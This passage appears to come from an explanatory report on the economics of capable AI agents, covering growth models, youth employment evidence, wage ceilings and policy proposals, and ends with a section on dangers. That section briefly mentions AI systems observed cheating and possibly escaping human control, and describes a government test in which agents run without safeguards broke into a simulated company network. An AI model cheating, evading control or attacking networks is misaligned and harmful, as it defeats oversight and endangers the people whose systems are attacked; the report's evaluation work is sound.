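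### Expertise, money and delivery

A medicine helps only the people who get it. If a vaccine protects 60% of the children who receive it and reaches half of all children, it protects 30% of all children. If scientists raised its effectiveness to 90%, it would protect 45%. If health workers instead got the original vaccine to 90% of children, it would protect 54%. Doing both would protect 81%.

Smallpox shows how long delivery can take. Edward Jenner tested a vaccine in 1796, but the World Health Organization did not declare the disease eradicated until 1980. For much of that time, the world lacked the organisation and political will to reach everyone. Inventions also helped, including a freeze-dried vaccine that survived in hot countries and a simple forked needle that used less vaccine per person. Agents could likewise help delivery most by designing treatments that are cheap, easy to store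 and simple enough for a nurse to give.

Agents could also supply expertise where specialists are scarce. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Some clinicians had a tool that used an OpenAI model to read their notes during a visit and warn them about possible mistakes. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool.

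The tool gave advice and left every decision to the clinician, so it was an assistant rather than an agent. OpenAI ran the study with the company that operates the clinics. The reviewers judged written records, which could have looked better partly because the tool encouraged fuller notes. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in how patients said they felt afterwards, but many people recover from common illnesses even after a mistake, so the study could easily have missed a small benefit. The study still shows that useful AI help can fit into a busy clinic in a poorer country. These clinics already had computers, medicines and trained staff, and a village without them would gain much less.

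Poverty is harder for agents to solve. Amodei is less confident about it than about medicine, because corruption, weak institutions and distrust can block a good plan, and he doesn't think governments should hand economic policy over to AI. Output per person is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. Advice on crops or taxes could help a farmer or a small business, and faster growth could pay for schools and roads. But a farmer who already knows that fertiliser would raise the harvest may not be able to afford it, or may have no road to take the extra grain to market. Governments could give poor people money without new technology, but the main obstacle is that voters and politicians have other priorities.

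Climate change involves both kinds of problem. Engineers already know how to generate electricity from sun and wind, but countries still have to build power lines, replace working power stations and agree on who pays. Each country also benefits from the others' emissions cuts whether or not it makes its own. Expertise is a bigger constraint for steel, cement, aviation and long-term energy storage, where clean methods still tend to cost more. AI systems have already proposed a very large number of new crystals that might be useful as materials, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, though most of the work of making and testing them remains. If one of these materials led to a much cheaper battery, people would have a reason to buy it even in countries that never agreed on a climate policy.

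## How much economic growth could follow?

Estimates of how AI could affect economic growth range from an extra 0.1 percentage points a year or less to total growth of 30% a year or more. US output has grown by about 3% a year since 1947 and productivity by about 2%, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*. An economy growing at 2% a year doubles in 35 years, and one growing at 30% doubles in less than three. The low estimates count savings on tasks people already do, while the high ones assume machines could replace nearly all labour, including the labour of inventing better machines. Economists disagree most about how much the tasks AI can't do would limit growth.

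### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel prize-winning economist at MIT. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses a version of Hulten's theorem, which links savings on single tasks to the productivity of a whole economy:

productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Productivity here means total factor productivity, the output per combined unit of labour and capital. If tasks that make up 10% of the economy's costs become 20% cheaper, the economy can produce the same output for 2% less.

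Acemoglu estimates that tasks exposed to AI make up about 20% of the economy, using the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. He assumes that firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of these within ten years, a figure he takes from a study of computer vision. This leaves 4.6% of tasks. On those, he expects AI to save 27% of labour costs, the average from two studies of early AI assistants. Labour accounts for a little over half the cost of the tasks, so the saving on their total cost is about 14.4%. The productivity gain is therefore 0.046 × 0.144, or about 0.7% over ten years. He expects GDP to grow more, by 1.1% to 1.6% over the decade, because firms would also invest more.

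All of these inputs predate today's agents. The table changes them one at a time and then together.

| Change to the inputs | Tasks affected | Cost saving | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.7% |
| Exposed share rises from 20% to 46% | 10.6% | 14.4% | 1.5% |
| Firms automate half of the exposed tasks, not 23% | 10% | 14.4% | 1.4% |
| Labour saving rises from 27% to 57% | 4.6% | 30% | 1.4% |
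| All three | 23% | 30% | 7% |

The 46% is the share of US wages that goes to jobs people could do entirely from home. The 57% is the time saved if a professional works 2.3 times as fast, the estimate for GPT-5.5 on GDPval's tasks after allowing for review. The share that firms automate is a guess. Each change roughly doubles the result, and together they raise it about tenfold, to 0.7% a year. This may be too high, because ordinary work is messier than GDPval. But it matches an estimate by the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year, as Jones and Tonetti (2026) note in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*

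This formula can't predict explosive growth, whatever the inputs, because AI can't save more than the tasks cost now. Even if AI did all the labour in the 46% for free, there would be a one-time gain of about 25%. Hulten's theorem is also an approximation that works best for small changes, and this use of it leaves out new products and faster research. The formula is a reasonable way to estimate what AI assistants might do in a decade, but a poor guide to what would happen if AI could do most jobs.

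### The case for explosive growth

In an ordinary economy, people can build more machines but can't build more workers. A bakery with ten ovens and two bakers gains little from an eleventh oven. If robots could do the bakers' work, the owner could buy ovens and robots together, and twice as many of both would make twice as much bread. An economy in which machines did all the work could keep growing just by reinvesting part of what it produced:

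growth rate = share of output invested × output per unit of capital − depreciation

If such an economy invests 20% of its output, produces $1 a year for every $2.50 of capital and loses 5% of its capital to wear each year, it grows by 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05 = 3% a year, with no new inventions and no extra people. Growth would be 11% a year if a dollar spent on machines produced twice as much output, and 35% if it produced five times as much.

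The machines could also do research. Higher output would pay for more research, which would improve the machines and raise output again, so the growth rate would increase. A similar loop may have operated for much of human history, when more people had more ideas, which improved farming and so fed more people. That loop ended when richer families began to have fewer children. An AI workforce would restore it, since companies could turn extra income directly into more AI workers.

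Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, review the arguments for economic growth about ten times as fast as today's. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), they put the odds of such growth by 2100 at roughly 50% if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour. They think regulation, physical limits or a failure to make AI systems behave as intended could prevent it even then.

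Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates the feedback loop. Investors pay for computing power, which together with better algorithms produces more capable AI. The AI can then do a larger share of tasks, which raises output, and people decide how much of that output to invest in chips, factories and research. The model includes adjustment costs, which make expanding quickly more expensive than expanding slowly, as happens when many companies want a new power station in the same year. Users can change the assumptions on a website and see how projected growth changes.

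The weakest part of any such model is the link between computing power and the share of tasks AI can do. Nobody knows whether more computing power would be enough to automate nursing, for example, or how much it would take. *GATE* is therefore more useful for finding out which assumptions lead to explosive growth than for predicting when it might happen.

### Weak links

The main argument against explosive growth is that if every task in a process is essential, doing some of them very well can't make up for the ones that go badly or slowly. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, illustrates this with the space shuttle Challenger, which was destroyed in 1986 by the failure of one rubber seal, although thousands of other parts worked. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes his example of computers. An ordinary desktop has about 100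 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive, and US growth has stayed at about 2%.

Economists measure this effect with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, tasks are poor substitutes. Suppose an economy has two equally important groups of tasks, with outputs A and B that both start at 1, and σ is 0.5. Total output is then

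output = 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ A + 0.5 ÷ B)

If AI makes A ten times as large and B stays the same, total output rises from 1 to 1.82. If A becomes unlimited, output rises only to 2. Making half of all tasks unlimited therefore just doubles output. The general formula from Jones and Tonetti is

output after ÷ output before = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

where s is the share of total costs that goes to the tasks AI makes unlimited. At a σ of 0.5, unlimited output on 90% of tasks makes the economy ten times as large, and on 99% it makes the economy 100 times as large. Most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks.

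Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to software, which makes up about 2% of US GDP, and find that unlimited software would raise GDP by about 2%. They also apply it to all work a person could do remotely on a computer, which they assume earns half of labour's income, or a third of GDP. If AI made this work unlimited, GDP would rise by 18% at a σ of 0.3, their preferred value, and by 50% at 0.5, and it would more than triple at 0.75. If σ were 1 or more, making a single task unlimited would make total output unlimited.

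Spread over ten years, the 18% gain would add about 1.7 percentage points to annual growth, nearly doubling the usual rise in productivity. They describe it as small, which it is compared with an infinite gain.

The formula also assumes that the amount of other work stays fixed, so the people whose tasks AI takes over produce nothing elsewhere. In the two-group example, if all the workers and equipment from A moved to B and were just as productive there, B's output would double and total output would be four times its original size instead of twice. In the remote-work case at a σ of 0.3, moving all the office workers into the tasks that still need people would raise the gain from 18% to about 48%. That is an upper limit, since a tax lawyer would need time to become a good electrician.

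The result depends heavily on σ. One recent estimate of σ for capital and labour is 0.4 to 0.5, which supports the view that people and machines have been poor substitutes. But substitution usually gets easier when people have time to reorganise. For example, email made most letters unnecessary, so nobody built a robot to carry them from door to door. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor questions the model's assumption that the set of tasks is fixed, and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040.

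Jones and Tonetti allow for better methods. They treat a new way of doing something as an improvement in an old task, such as tilling soil, which people did first by hand, then with an ox and now with a tractor. Email also counts as an improvement if the task is delivering a message. They also argue that entirely new tasks could add weak links instead of removing them. So the disagreement is about how fast AI would find ways around the remaining weak links, and we can't settle that from past rates of invention if AI does the inventing.

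### How feedback changes the forecast

The estimates of a one-off gain of 18% or 50% leave out AI's effect on research, so Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research. If machines improve as fast as they have across US private business, growth rises from 2% now to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been at constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2% and reaches nearly 10% by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. No real economy could have infinite income, so this result means only that growth would accelerate until something outside the model stopped it.

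The two runs differ so much because of the strength of the feedback, which the model calls Φ. If total output rises by 1%, the extra research it pays for eventually raises output per person by Φ%. When Φ is below 1, growth per person settles at

long-run growth = Φ × population growth ÷ (1 − Φ)

With population growth of 1% a year, a Φ of 0.5 gives long-run growth of 1%, a Φ of 0.8 gives 4%, and a Φ of 0.95 gives 19%. If Φ is 1 or higher, growth keeps accelerating. Jones and Tonetti calculate a Φ of about 0.95 for private business and about 2 for the computer industry. With a Φ of 0.95, the economy approaches 19% growth extremely slowly. A modest disagreement about the strength of the feedback can therefore change long-run growth forecasts by a factor of ten or more.

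Historical evidence gives some support for weak links. According to Jones and Tonetti, if machines had never spread to new tasks after 1950, the US private business sector would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023, even if existing machines had improved as fast as they did. But the calculation relies heavily on ChatGPT's judgement of which tasks firms had automated in each period. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines in private business improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, but that minimum falls to 0.1 if the true rate of automation was half the estimated rate.

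The slower run also assumes that AI will resemble past automation, which people who expect explosive growth deny. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between the two camps to weak links. How many tasks AI takes over in the next 15 years probably matters as much. If agents remain poor at judgement and robots spread slowly, weak links will hold growth well below 10%. If AI takes over nearly all research within a few years and then improves robots quickly, growth could be faster than in the computer-industry run.

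### Forecasts from economists and official bodies

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger and colleagues surveyed experts and the public about AI progress and its economic effects. The respondents included 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts and 38 people with a record of very accurate forecasts. The median forecast in every group was US growth of 2.5% a year, above the 1.7% to 2% in standard forecasts.

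The researchers then asked about a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, at no higher cost, and robots can help in any home or factory. The economists still expected growth of only 3.5%. For their forecasts in general, they cited reasons such as slow adoption, an ageing population and shortages of infrastructure. The scenario specified what AI could do, but not how widely people would use it. The experts disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive.

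The 3.5% figure deserves some weight because economists know how long electricity and computers took to raise productivity. But people still did most of the thinking with those technologies, so the rapid scenario has no close historical precedent. The survey also closed in February 2026, before most of the year's results in mathematics and AI research.

Karger and colleagues also collect other estimates, including those of the Penn Wharton Budget Model (a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania) and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries). The table lists these with the other figures. Some figures are additions to normal growth, and others are total growth rates.

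| Source | What the figure measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | Total addition to US GDP | 1.5% by 2035, 3.7% by 2075 |
| Acemoglu | Addition to productivity growth over ten years | About 0.07 points a year |
| OECD | Addition to labour productivity growth over ten years in highly exposed countries | 0.4 to 1.3 points a year |
| Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues | Total US growth | 2.5% a year, or 3.5% with rapid AI progress |
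| Jones and Tonetti, computer-industry run | Total growth in 2040 | Nearly 10% a year |
| Bayesian Investor | Total growth by 2040 | At least 30% a year |

Official short-term forecasts show no sign of explosive growth. In October 2026, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) predicted US growth of 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027, and world growth of 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, as Kurtenbach (2026) reported in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*. The IMF said the AI boom was offsetting damage from high oil prices, but it assumed that the boom would moderate. Much of the boost so far has come from demand for chips and other equipment.

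### The falling price of AI

A model's economic effect also depends on what it costs to run, and that cost is falling quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents per question.

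By this measure, AI has become cheaper about four times as fast as DNA sequencing and 18 times as fast as lithium batteries. Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at a rate equal to 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. An earlier study, *The Price of Progress* (2025), found that prices fell five- to tenfold a year. The estimates vary with the method, but all show a very fast decline. A reader replying to Roodman and Bye pointed out that AI companies have been selling at a loss, so some of the decline may not last.

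Cheaper AI saves little on tasks that people have to check. A 13-fold cut in GPT-5's cost would save only about 70 cents per GDPval task, because nearly all of the cost is the professional's review.

The price matters much more for agents that run for days or try thousands of approaches. If prices fell 13-fold in a year, the median OpenAI researcher's $2,400 a day of agent use would cost about $185, which many ordinary employers could afford. Lower prices also make it practical to automate poorly paid work and to run the huge numbers of AI researchers that the explosive-growth models depend on.

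### What growth figures leave out

GDP measures the market value of what an economy produces, so it misses much of the benefit of anything cheap or free. If a family gets tax advice from a free chatbot instead of paying an accountant $300, and spends the money on a weekend away, their total spending stays the same even though they now have a holiday as well as the same advice.

Health gains are even harder to see in the figures. If a $50 treatment gives a retired person ten more healthy years, GDP includes the $50 and whatever the person spends in that time, but not the value of the extra years themselves. A cure can even reduce measured spending if it replaces years of expensive hospital care. If AI did for medicine what Amodei hopes, growth figures could badly understate the improvement in people's lives.

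They can also overstate it. Acemoglu points out that some of the new work AI creates may be harmful, such as designing algorithms that manipulate people online, but it still counts as output. GDP also doesn't subtract the risk of a disaster. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, warns that weak links could bring the dangers of AI sooner than its benefits, because an attacker needs to break only one.

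An average also doesn't show who gains. If output per person rose by 20% and all of it went to the richest tenth, the other nine-tenths would be no better off. In the rapid scenario, the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected the wealthiest tenth of US households to own 80% of all wealth by 2050. The gains are already uneven between countries. The IMF found that 32 countries accounted for 95% of world growth in October 2026, down from 54 in April, partly because AI-related demand is so concentrated.

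## What could happen to jobs and wages?

AI agents could make most workers richer, or they could leave many without well-paid work even if the economy grows quickly. So far, researchers have found no mass job losses, but US employers have been hiring fewer young people in the occupations most exposed to AI. If agents could eventually do nearly all work, people might still have jobs, but economic models suggest that the cost of computing would limit people's wages and that most income would go to the owners of the machines.

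### Why automation can create or destroy jobs

An agent that takes over a task displaces the people who used to do it. It also makes the product cheaper, so customers may buy more, which creates more work in the tasks that still need people. AI can add new tasks too, such as checking an agent's output.

Suppose a bookkeeper spends ten hours a month on a client's accounts, and an agent takes over the five hours spent entering invoices and matching payments. What happens to the number of bookkeepers depends on how strongly demand responds to the price, which economists call the price elasticity, ε:

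employment after ÷ employment before = (hours per client after ÷ before) × (price after ÷ before)^(−ε)

If the price also halves and ε is 0.5, demand rises by 41%, but each client needs half as many hours, so employment falls by 29%. If ε is 1.5, demand nearly triples and employment rises by 41%. But if the agent's fee and other costs keep the price at 70% of its old level, employment falls by 15% even with ε at 1.5. Demand may also stop responding to lower prices once every small business has the accounts it needs.

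Wages depend on which tasks agents leave to people. If an agent does the data entry, the bookkeeper's job becomes mostly investigating odd transactions and advising clients. Fewer people can do that work, so it may pay better. If the agent does the investigating and leaves the bookkeeper to scan receipts, many more people could do the job, and its pay would probably fall. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian note in *Discussion* (2025) that wages have historically fallen when automation mainly took over workers' most expert tasks. If an agent did all of the bookkeeper's work, no increase in demand for bookkeeping would help bookkeepers.

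AI has already created new tasks for some workers. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports a Danish survey in which about 17% of chatbot users at workplaces that promoted AI had taken on new tasks because of it, compared with 8% elsewhere. These tasks included reviewing AI output and writing rules for using AI. Most users (85%) spent the time they saved on other parts of their job.

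### Fewer openings for young workers

The best-known employment study is *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), first released in August 2025 and since extended to June 2026. It uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. The main sample follows a fixed set of firms with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers. The researchers divided occupations into five groups by AI exposure, mainly using ratings by Eloundou and colleagues.

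Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. Employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 4%.

Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The same calculation gave a gap of 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

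Employers mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more of them. Base pay hardly changed, though the records don't include bonuses or shares. An experienced accountant might therefore notice no change while a new graduate struggles to find a first job.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on whether people hand tasks over to Claude or work on them with it. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people mainly handed tasks over, with no similar decline where they mainly collaborated with Claude. This is the best evidence in the study that AI contributed to the decline, but it is still a correlation.

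### What else could explain the gap?

US interest rates began rising in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, and higher rates discourage hiring. But the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. After accounting for this sensitivity, the estimated decline for young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth, is about 18%. The sensitivity measure uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss some of the effect of higher rates on office work.

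Earlier over-hiring explains part of the fall. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic, but leaving out computer occupations barely changes the result. Across all exposed occupations, young people's relative employment rose by about 13 percentage points by mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall reversed that rise. The reversal was complete by November 2022, so it can't explain the other 17. However, the decline began before ChatGPT, and whatever caused it may have continued.

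Accounting for the share of graduates in each occupation makes the biggest difference, halving the estimated decline from 18% to 9%. Also accounting for interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8%, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared. But AI may also be best at replacing knowledge that people learn from textbooks, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect.

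Another 2026 study, by Lambert and Schindler, found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to payroll data and found that the link remained. They suspect the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used data from job advertisements and online professional profiles.

When researchers used five other measures of exposure to AI, young people's employment in the most exposed group still fell by 10% to 13%. But these measures describe occupations and don't record which employers use AI.

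Official statistics give a weaker result. In the American Community Survey, employment of young workers grew 2.2 percentage points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024, a difference within the margin of error. The comparable gap in ADP payroll data was 13.2 points. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services (21 and 23 points) and differ mainly in education, health and public administration.

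Part of the disagreement may come from a change in how the Census Bureau weighted its 2024 survey. ADP's clients are also larger than typical firms, so some young people may have found work at small companies outside the sample. A Census Bureau study by Tucker, based on government records, found a pattern in the same direction as ADP's. The decline is probably real, but it is likely smaller than 19% nationally.

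### Denmark's employment records

Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including software development, accounting and customer support. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024, then compared how workers and workplaces that adopted AI had fared since ChatGPT's release with how similar non-adopters had.

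The study found no effect of chatbots on earnings or recorded hours, and its estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2%. Even people who used chatbots daily or reported large time savings earned no more than comparable non-users. Young workers' employment fell in exposed occupations, as in the United States, but it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use.

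This is strong evidence against the simplest explanation, in which a company adopts a chatbot and then stops hiring juniors, but weaker evidence about whole occupations. Suppose AI lets adopters do the same work with fewer people, and they use the savings to win customers from rivals. If adopters and rivals both end up with 5% fewer staff, comparing them shows no effect even though the occupation has shrunk by 5%. Firms that haven't adopted AI may also delay hiring because they expect to adopt it soon.

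The Danish records also end before the best agents reached a time horizon of an hour and a half, and the US gap has kept widening since then. Timing can't explain the whole difference, though, because a large gap had already opened in the ADP data by 2024.

Workers in Denmark who adopted AI tools were more likely to have changed occupation, and the earnings of those who changed grew 12 percentage points faster than other employed people's. AI may have helped them do work that used to require more training, although ambitious people may simply be more likely both to try new tools and to change jobs.

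### Job cuts that employers attribute to AI

US employers attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, according to *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (2026) from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which uses figures from the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas. That is more than in the previous three years combined, since the consultancy's *Challenger Report* (2025) counted 71,683 from 2023 to November 2025. In May 2026 alone, employers attributed 38,579 of 97,006 announced cuts, or 40%, to AI, CME Group (2026) reported.

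These figures are based on what employers said, which may differ from AI's actual effect on jobs. A company with falling sales may prefer to tell investors that it is becoming more efficient. Other companies may cut staff to pay for AI equipment, or because they expect agents to do the work later. Announced cuts also don't always lead to job losses.

Some of the increase in job cuts attributed to AI may come from employers giving a different reason for cuts they would have made anyway. Employers announced 397,755 job cuts for all reasons in the first five months of 2026, down from 696,309 a year earlier, when the total included mass layoffs by the federal government. Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated* (2026) quotes a Challenger executive as saying that, without those layoffs, announcements in early 2026 closely followed the previous year's pattern. AI's share of the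 cuts had therefore grown without an obvious rise in the total.

The count could also be too low, because a company that stops recruiting graduates without laying anyone off isn't included. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found this kind of reduced hiring. Even if AI caused all 100,000 cuts, they would amount to fewer than one in every 1,000 US jobs, so the effect would be hard to see in national employment.

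### When agents can do nearly everything

Past experience is a poor guide to an economy in which few tasks still need people. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models such an economy as a race between automation and investment. Automation crowds workers into fewer tasks, which lowers the value of their work. Investment in computers, robots and other equipment raises the value of the work people still do, because the machines depend on that work.

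In the model, workers earn more than machines as long as

machines per worker > share of tasks automated ÷ (1 − share of tasks automated)

where one unit of machinery can do as much as one worker on an automated task. Korinek and Suh start with 4.6 units of machinery per worker and 61% of tasks automated. The table applies their formulas to show what would happen if automation continued but nobody built more machines. Output and wages start at 100.

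| Share of tasks automated | Output | Wages | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 100 | 100 | 66% |
| 70% | 119 | 83 | 46% |
| 80% | 131 | 44 | 22% |
| 82% or more | 131 | 36 | 18% |

Output rises by nearly a third while wages fall by almost two thirds. But if the economy had ten times as many machines by the time it had automated 80% of tasks, wages would be almost five times their starting level instead of less than half of it. Automation can therefore make workers much richer or much poorer, depending on how quickly investment adds machines.

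If some tasks always remain for people, what happens to wages depends on the speed of automation. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, machinery can grow by about 18% a year in the long run. Automating 1% of the remaining human tasks each year makes wages grow by 2% a year, and automating 9% makes them grow by 18%. If 12% of the remaining tasks are automated each year, wage growth falls to 12%, because investment can no longer keep up with automation. If the rate is above 18%, wages eventually fall to what machines earn and stop growing.

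Wages also collapse if machines learn to do every task. When Korinek and Suh simulate full automation over 20 years, wages rise a little at first but collapse before automation is complete. When full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In another simulation, AI rapidly automates many tasks but leaves some that are very hard to automate. Wages fall at first, then start growing again around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

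These runs illustrate how the model works and are not forecasts. They also leave out scarce resources such as land and minerals, which can leave workers worse off. When 10% of income goes to the owners of such resources, wages peak after about ten years even with slow automation, because investment can't keep growing fast enough.

### A ceiling on wages

People could still find work in a fully automated economy. An AI system might be better than a person at everything, but its owner would have to give up some other use of the computing power to replace that person. Economists call this comparative advantage, and optimists often cite it as a reason to expect that there will always be jobs. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, agrees that people could keep working but shows why their pay might stop growing:

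highest possible wage = computing needed to replace the worker × value of a unit of computing

If $30 of computing can replace an hour of someone's work, no employer will pay that person more than $30 an hour. This ceiling applies even to jobs that companies leave to people, since companies would automate those jobs if wages rose above it. If the computing cost fell to $3, the ceiling would fall to $3 too. In Restrepo's model, the ceiling eventually stops falling, because each job requires a minimum amount of computing and computing remains valuable for other work. AI prices are still falling so quickly that this minimum could be a long way off.

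Labour's share of income can shrink towards zero without any fall in wages. Suppose all human work is worth as much as 10 units of computing, and the economy also has 10 units of computing. Workers then earn half of all income. If computing grows to 990 units and nothing else changes, output rises from 20 to 1,000. Workers earn the same amount as before, but this is now 1% of income, and the other 99% goes to the owners of the computing.

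Restrepo also argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI, because workers could always set up an area without AI and produce what they used to. But the comparison is with an economy that has no computing at all. Similarly, in Korinek and Suh's model, the wage after full automation is equal to the wage with no automation and far below the peak in between. Today's workers already benefit from a lot of automation, so they could lose from more of it, as Thompson and colleagues also note.

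An AI-free area would also have to compete with much richer AI companies for the land and energy it needs. Restrepo replies that even then, the combined total of wages and income from land and other scarce resources would rise. That wouldn't help a worker who owns no land, and a rise in total wages could still leave many people with less.

Some work might escape the ceiling because customers want a person to do it. Thompson and colleagues give sport as an example, where human effort is the point. Richer customers might also spend more on live music, restaurants or personal care, and Korinek and Suh find that enough jobs of this kind could keep wages growing. Restrepo doubts this preference is that strong, and asks whether many patients would insist on a human therapist if an AI one were always available, knew them perfectly and never got tired.

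How suddenly wages change depends on what holds automation back. If computing power is scarce, companies automate gradually and workers have time to move to other work. If companies have plenty of computing power and are waiting for a better model, wages in an occupation can drop as soon as it arrives. Thompson and colleagues expect some tasks to be automated when models improve and others when computing gets cheaper. Mertens and colleagues think the gradual improvement they found in AI's performance on written tasks gives governments time to prepare, but it also leaves fewer kinds of work fully protected.

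### Proposals for sharing the gains

The most direct proposal is a universal income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. Giving every American $12,000 a year would take about 13% of current US output. If output per person tripled, the same payment would take a little over 4%. But people could lose their jobs years before output rose that much. Another lasting risk is political, because people who depend on the payment would have little leverage if a future government cut it. Funding the payment would be harder for countries with no large AI companies to tax.

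Restrepo also suggests treating computing as a public resource, like land, and sharing the income from it with everyone. Countries without AI companies could buy shares in foreign ones. Acquiring the assets would be difficult. Taking them without full payment would discourage companies from building more, and buying them at today's prices could be a bad investment. Korinek and Suh expect computing to earn very high returns at first but eventually no more than other capital. A fund that owned a broad range of companies would reduce this risk but would still need a lot of money to start.

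Governments could instead slow automation, for example by taxing companies that replace workers with AI. In Korinek and Suh's scenarios with full automation, this could benefit workers a great deal, but the economy would lose a growing share of its potential output. That loss could include better medicines. A country acting alone might also lose business to others. Tax officials would struggle to tell whether an agent is replacing a worker or helping one, since the same agent can do both.

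Another option is to reserve some jobs for people even when machines could do them. This is easiest to defend for judges or priests, where people may care who makes the decision. It is much harder to defend in medicine if an AI system is clearly better, because patients would receive worse care so that other people could keep their jobs.

For a sudden and uneven transition, Restrepo emphasises helping workers share the risk. Wage insurance could do this by covering part of the lost pay when someone has to take a lower-paid job. But it would not help graduates who never got a first job, the group for whom the current evidence is most worrying. Retraining could help them, unless agents learned the new tasks first.

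Since nobody knows which scenario will happen, *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) argues that policy needs to adapt as events unfold. A government could, for example, pass a law now that raises payments automatically if labour's share of income falls below a set level. This would avoid paying for a crisis that never comes. But the payments might start too late for the first people to lose out, because young workers' job prospects could worsen for years without much change in a national average.

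## What other dangers come with agents this capable?

AI agents that are good at paid work could also help criminals, take actions their users never wanted, escape people's control, or leave most people with little influence over their own societies. Evidence for the first two dangers includes real incidents, most of them minor so far. The concern that people could lose control of AI is based on observed cheating by AI systems, laboratory experiments, and an argument about what more capable AI would do. Only the gradual loss of influence rests almost entirely on an argument about the future.

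### Skills that also serve attackers

Training that makes an agent a better software engineer also tends to make it a better hacker, because breaking into a computer network involves reading technical documentation, trying commands, noticing what failed and writing small programs. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, sees attack skills as increasingly a by-product of general progress.

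In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network so far. The agents started with no passwords, only a computer that could reach the network (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). They had to take over the section that held the company's research, and AISI had not planted any way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

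Twelve successes in a row don't prove that an agent would always succeed. An agent with a true success rate of 78% would still have about a 5% chance of doing this.

The conditions also favoured the agents. AISI ran the models without the safeguards that normally block requests to attack a network. The simulated computers had automatic protection, but there was no security team, human or AI, to respond to an alarm. AISI had turned off one of Windows' defences, and a badly configured router gave the agents a better starting position than AISI had intended. But AISI thinks a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the agents' results. The test is good experimental evidence that agents can break into a fairly well-protected network when nobody is watching, though a competent security team would have had 15 hours to notice the attack.

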